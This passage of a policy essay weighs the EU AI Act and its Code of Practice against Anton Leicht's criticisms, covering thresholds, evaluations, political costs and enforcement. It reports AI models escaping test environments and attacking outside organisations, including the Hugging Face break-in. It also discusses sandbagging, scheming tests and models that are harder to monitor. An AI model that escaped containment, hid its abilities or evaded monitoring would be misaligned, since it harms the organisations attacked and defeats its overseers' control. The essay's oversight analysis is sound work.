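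The chapter repairs part of what Leicht complained about. Companies can schedule interim tests by the computation a model uses to answer, as well as by training computation. Evaluators are supposed to vary the answering computation and the model's tools to find out what it can really do. If using more computation to answer materially changes a model's abilities, the company may have to update its Model Report. In the example above, the step from short answers to long reasoning could therefore require a new risk assessment, even though the model's class stays the same. But a model below the threshold that gains just as much from long reasoning stays outside the chapter unless the Commission designates it.

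### Rules for any technology and if-then rules

Leicht considers two ways of writing rules for a technology whose future form nobody knows. One is to choose measures that make sense however the technology develops, such as transparency, reporting, whistleblower protection, safety protocols and outside evaluation. Much of the Code consists of such measures.

He approves of such measures but doubts that they can settle the largest questions, because a rule that avoids technical detail will also miss what is distinctive about the AI that eventually arrives. He also thinks they are politically weak, because a politician who hears that AI is the riskiest technology ever, and that the remedy is a reporting duty, has little reason to take up the cause. When readers objected, he granted that modest proposals suit many supporters, but he thought they would not produce champions who do the groundwork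 on a bill. This second criticism is about getting a law passed, though, and the EU already had one by July 2025.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) answers the worry about substance. Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, wrote this Carnegie Endowment report with twelve others, including the lead author, Scott Singer, who has also written with Leicht. It concerns SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. The report starts from much the same dilemma as Leicht does, that governments may entrench bad policy if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. It argues that early rules should generate the evidence for later ones. Leicht accepts that transparency helps policymakers see where the technology is going, and Ziosi and her co-authors don't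 think regulation should stop at SB 53, but they are more confident than he is that the evidence will come in time.

The other option is if-then regulation, which lawmakers pass now but apply only once AI meets some technical condition. Leicht thinks nobody can write the condition well. If it is vague, such as the verdict of an expert panel, companies can't tell what to expect. If it is precise, such as a test score, companies can train a model for the test or make a capable model look weak, which researchers call sandbagging. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

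The EU rules include a precise condition, the compute threshold, and one that is close to the expert verdict Leicht warns about, an alert from the scientific panel. The Code adds risk tiers, which work as if-then rules inside each company. It also requires evaluators to guard against sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities. But the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so Leicht's worry about manipulation still applies. His point about political credit fits less well, because a provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce risks from the start.

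### Company frameworks and evaluations

The Code's central document resembles something Leicht had told policymakers to avoid. By 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published frontier safety frameworks, their own policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. In their essay on corporate AI labs that year, Leicht and Hermle argued that such a policy lasts only as long as the company's leadership wants it to. They noted that Meta had published none and had suffered no visible harm to its business. They thought writing the frameworks into law would not help much, because the result would be an ordinary AI law based on the companies' outline. They also expected companies to favour mechanisms that they can evade or that suit their own technical strengths.

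The Code addresses the objection about enforcement better than the one about authorship. A signatory has to give the AI Office its framework and justify later changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026. Independent experts, not companies, wrote the procedure, but they adopted the companies' basic idea, and each company still decides which risk tiers to use and how much risk to accept.

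Leicht's essay on evaluations, probably from late 2024, discusses their politics and leaves aside their technical merit. He thought evaluation organisations were vulnerable because they often shared funders with the groups lobbying to make evaluations compulsory. They also had reason to look for frightening abilities, which make headlines, and to neglect propensities, meaning what a model tends to do without prompting. Readers could then draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If a model schemed in a test, worried readers saw a dangerous ability, while sceptics saw a model following instructions.

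The Code helps by requiring companies to consider models' propensities as well as their capabilities. It does less for evaluators' independence, because the company picks the outside evaluator. Leicht wanted governments or other parties with no stake in the industry to hire evaluators. Article 92 of the Act comes closer to that by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Neither the Code nor the Act can resolve disagreement about what a scheming test proves.

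Leicht's main worry was that people were learning to ignore alarming evaluation results because companies kept publishing them and releasing the models anyway. He wanted each evaluation to end in a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. The Code comes close to this by requiring companies to use test results in a recorded decision on whether to go ahead. But each company makes that decision by its own criteria, and if every Model Report ends in approval, companies will still be releasing models despite alarming results, with more documentation.

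## The political price of the rules and how far they reach

Leicht has political objections to the Act that better drafting could not resolve. He argues that the Act made AI safety advocates lose support they will need later, and that a European law can change little about what American developers do.

### What the Act cost its supporters

In his December 2024 article for Tech Policy Press, Leicht looks back on two years in which safety advocates tried to turn the attention that followed ChatGPT into law. The Act passed, but he writes that it "exhausted a lot of political goodwill" and remained very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. It also seemed to have left the French government set on interfering with safety efforts.

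Part of the damage came from the advocates' association with the Act's other supporters. The advocates mainly wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, which Leicht considers a valuable aim. But the bill was huge and included concessions to civil society groups that industry and right-wing parties disliked. When the bill nearly failed at the last minute, the advocates helped save it, which aligned them with everyone else who wanted it. Leicht expects the label "decel", meaning someone who wants to slow technology down, to stick to them.

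Timing made the political problem worse, because a rule against future risks creates paperwork immediately without visibly improving anyone's life. To win support for it, advocates have to describe frightening scenarios, and politicians remember the scenarios better than the caveats. Leicht's example is AI-assisted pathogen development. Some decision-makers came to think this danger was more urgent than it was, and advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models available then posed limited biological risk.

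The French example is weak, because France was already resisting rules on foundation models in 2023 to protect Mistral, and the Act may have exposed that opposition more than it created it. The point about allies has better support. In the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers left model providers' duties unchanged, so the part that safety advocates had asked for proved easier to defend than the high-risk rules. That fits Leicht's view that the other parts of the Act were the burden, but it also suggests that they did less harm to the general-purpose rules than he feared.

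Uuk reports that by autumn 2026 Axel Voss, a prominent German Christian Democrat and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, was complaining that the Commission's enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss is only one lawmaker, and he has long campaigned for AI liability rules. Still, his complaint would be surprising if the Act had made conservatives unwilling to support safety rules.

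### Institutions instead of binding rules

Leicht thinks advocates should have put more effort into public institutions like the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which test models and build expertise for their governments. In his view, such bodies meet little resistance when they are founded, and their advice will be influential once risks become concrete. Where politics has hurt them, he mostly blames the contentious policies attached to them. Criticism of the Act, for instance, also hurts the AI Office.

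Britain's institute has since continued as the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and gave it a mission closer to industry's. Leicht had wanted governments to write the institutes into law. That might have protected the American one, but Congress would have had to pass the law.

An institute without legal powers also depends on what companies choose to tell it. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Under Article 101 of the Act, a company that answers such a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

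The AI Office's size, on the other hand, supports Leicht's priorities, because the EU spent years on the wording of the rules and put much less into the staff who would have to apply them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began. That is roughly one official for each model that was above the compute threshold a year earlier, while the companies they regulate employ thousands.

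### Enforcement as a "poisoned" win

In February 2025, Leicht went further and warned the safety movement against "politically poisoned wins". His first example was pushing for the fullest possible enforcement of the remaining rules, in Europe and elsewhere. He also warned against another round of American state bills and alliances of convenience, such as one with environmentalists against data centres. He argued that opponents could then blame the movement for the most absurd effect of any of these laws, and that the movement would find it harder to change its agenda. He even suggested that it might distance itself from the kind of legislation people associated with it.

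In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went against Leicht's advice and wrote an open letter asking EU leaders for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their compute use and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

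By then the advocates could point to real break-ins, and Leicht had written that large-scale misuse or loss of control could turn politics back in favour of safety. Asking a regulator to apply its law is politically safer after an incident than it was in early 2025, when the danger was still hypothetical. Leicht's warning was reasonable when he gave it, but by his own reasoning it is weaker now.

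### Can Europe regulate companies in California?

Leicht's doubts about Europe's reach began with California, where most of the relevant developers are based, as he pointed out in his autumn 2024 essay on the SB-1047 veto. A government that wanted to interrupt an illegal training run or shut down a dangerous model would often need someone to do it there. If the bill had become law, its Frontier Model Board might have been a partner for foreign regulators. After the veto, he expected sceptical policymakers elsewhere to ask what use their laws were if California would not help to enforce them.

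By February 2025 he had extended the point to Washington. Leicht thought even the most comprehensive law in "auxiliary jurisdictions" was unlikely to change much of substance, because the major developers were powerful and had federal backing. He expected such a law mainly to affect how later debates looked. He does not define "auxiliary jurisdictions", and his example in that passage is Texas, but his list of poisoned wins includes Europe.

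In his later writing, Leicht looks for influence elsewhere. His newsletter's contents page lists a March 2025 post, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, with the subtitle "Why the stars might never align on preventative international governance of AI". In January 2026 he urged safety advocates to turn from global governance to the national interests of middle powers. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

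He is less consistent about whether they should build such models themselves. He had called building them economically unwise for Europe, but in a 2026 interview summarised by Reed, he proposed that allied democracies jointly spend about $500 billion over four years on frontier models. In this view, countries without economic leverage could do very little if the dominant power wanted something from them.

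Middle powers are still relevant. Leicht's June 2025 post *The Awareness Gap* opens with Rome, whose leaders noticed too late how much the city's safety depended on its provinces. But a country's influence comes from what it can offer or withhold, and the EU's main offer to American developers is its market. In May 2026 Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". If that happens, the EU's threat to keep a model out of Europe will lose force, because European businesses will already be competing for access.

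Leicht's argument is strongest for decisions inside a company, because the Commission can close the EU market to a model but can't stop a training run in an American data centre. The argument is weaker for releases in Europe, because the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based.

Leicht was right that much would depend on California, but the state is no longer as reluctant as he feared. In September 2025, after the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building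 AI without safeguards*.

### American pressure and the Code's signatories

The US federal government did put pressure on the EU. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies. On the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and the timing alone does not prove that it gave in to US pressure. Liability rules are still under debate, and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, argues for new ones in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

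In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the final Code anyway, and the duties began on schedule.

Most leading American developers then signed the Code. The Commission's first list, from August 2025, had 26 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

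Federal backing evidently did not lead most American companies to boycott the Code. But their signatures are weak evidence of European power, since several of them already had frontier safety frameworks like the one the Code requires. xAI's choice is more informative, because it accepted the chapter on severe risks but rejected the parts about copyright and documentation. This suggests that it objected to other rules more than to the safety rules.

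Washington's backing may also be less solid than when Leicht wrote. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress, though she said it would take time. President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation.

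### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before the requests. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers.

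The Hugging Face break-in was the harder case. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about how quickly it did so.

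Euronews made the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic public on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It had also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

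The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Act covers incidents in a test environment. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives that view some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release or use. The exclusion would also matter less for any model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

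OpenAI could also argue that the break-in happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. A case about what the company did after that date would be safer than one about the break-in.

Critics say the office is too slow and too small. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the AI safety unit. The newspaper also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, but here it summarises the Times's reporting.

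Four months without a formal case is not slow by the Commission's standards. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, about four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. That case was against X, and the first fine took almost two more years. On the same timetable, a first fine for a model provider would come around the end of 2028, by which time developers will have replaced the models concerned several times.

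### Influence beyond the EU

Defenders of the Act can answer Leicht that rules for the European market often spread beyond it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. The effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't move elsewhere, and a product that is cheaper to make to one standard than to several. The EU clearly has the market and the customers, but it is doubtful whether 36 people are a capable regulator.

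Whether it is cheaper for a company to follow one standard everywhere depends on what the rule requires. A developer that tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks has tested it for every country, and would gain little by training a less secure version for Americans. But a company can easily delay a release in Europe or leave out a feature. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU models that handle both images and text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Safety testing is therefore more likely to spread beyond the EU than rules about release.

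The Code can also serve as a baseline for other legislators. SB 53 covers some of the same ground, including published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, and the US proposal that Sacks criticised has the same compute threshold as the Act. These similarities don't prove that Americans copied Europe, since company frameworks came before both laws and SB 53 drew on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. But a developer that already prepares a framework for the EU has less reason to oppose a similar requirement in California.

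International agreements have made less progress, as Leicht expected. The EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. It is also raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. American resistance has so far prevented a global agreement.

### Waiting for visible harm

Much of Leicht's case depends on when the harm comes. In December 2024 he thought advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible and opponents found them harder to politicise. He acknowledged that this assumes risks will grow fairly smoothly, with warning shots along the way. Some serious scholars expect sudden jumps instead, and he agreed that his view is less persuasive if they are right.

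Eleven weeks later Leicht was more worried about this himself. He wrote that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly" and that the first serious accident might be a catastrophe, so waiting for a wake-up call was not "a very compelling strategy". He still wanted advocates to save their political capital, but this worry makes it harder to know what they should save it for.

So far, events have fit his smoother path better. In December 2024 he listed systems that could escape their human users among technologies that did not yet exist. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped. The result was a serious break-in rather than a disaster, the kind of warning shot he had hoped for.

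But a warning only helps if there is time to act on it. More than five years passed between the Commission proposing the Act and gaining its first powers to enforce it, or three years counting from the Parliament's text on foundation models in June 2023. If the EU had waited for the break-in and then moved at the same speed, it would have gained its first powers over model providers between 2029 and 2031. Leicht could answer that trusted institutions would have made the next law quicker to pass, but it would have had to be several years quicker to match what the AI Office could already do in August 2026.
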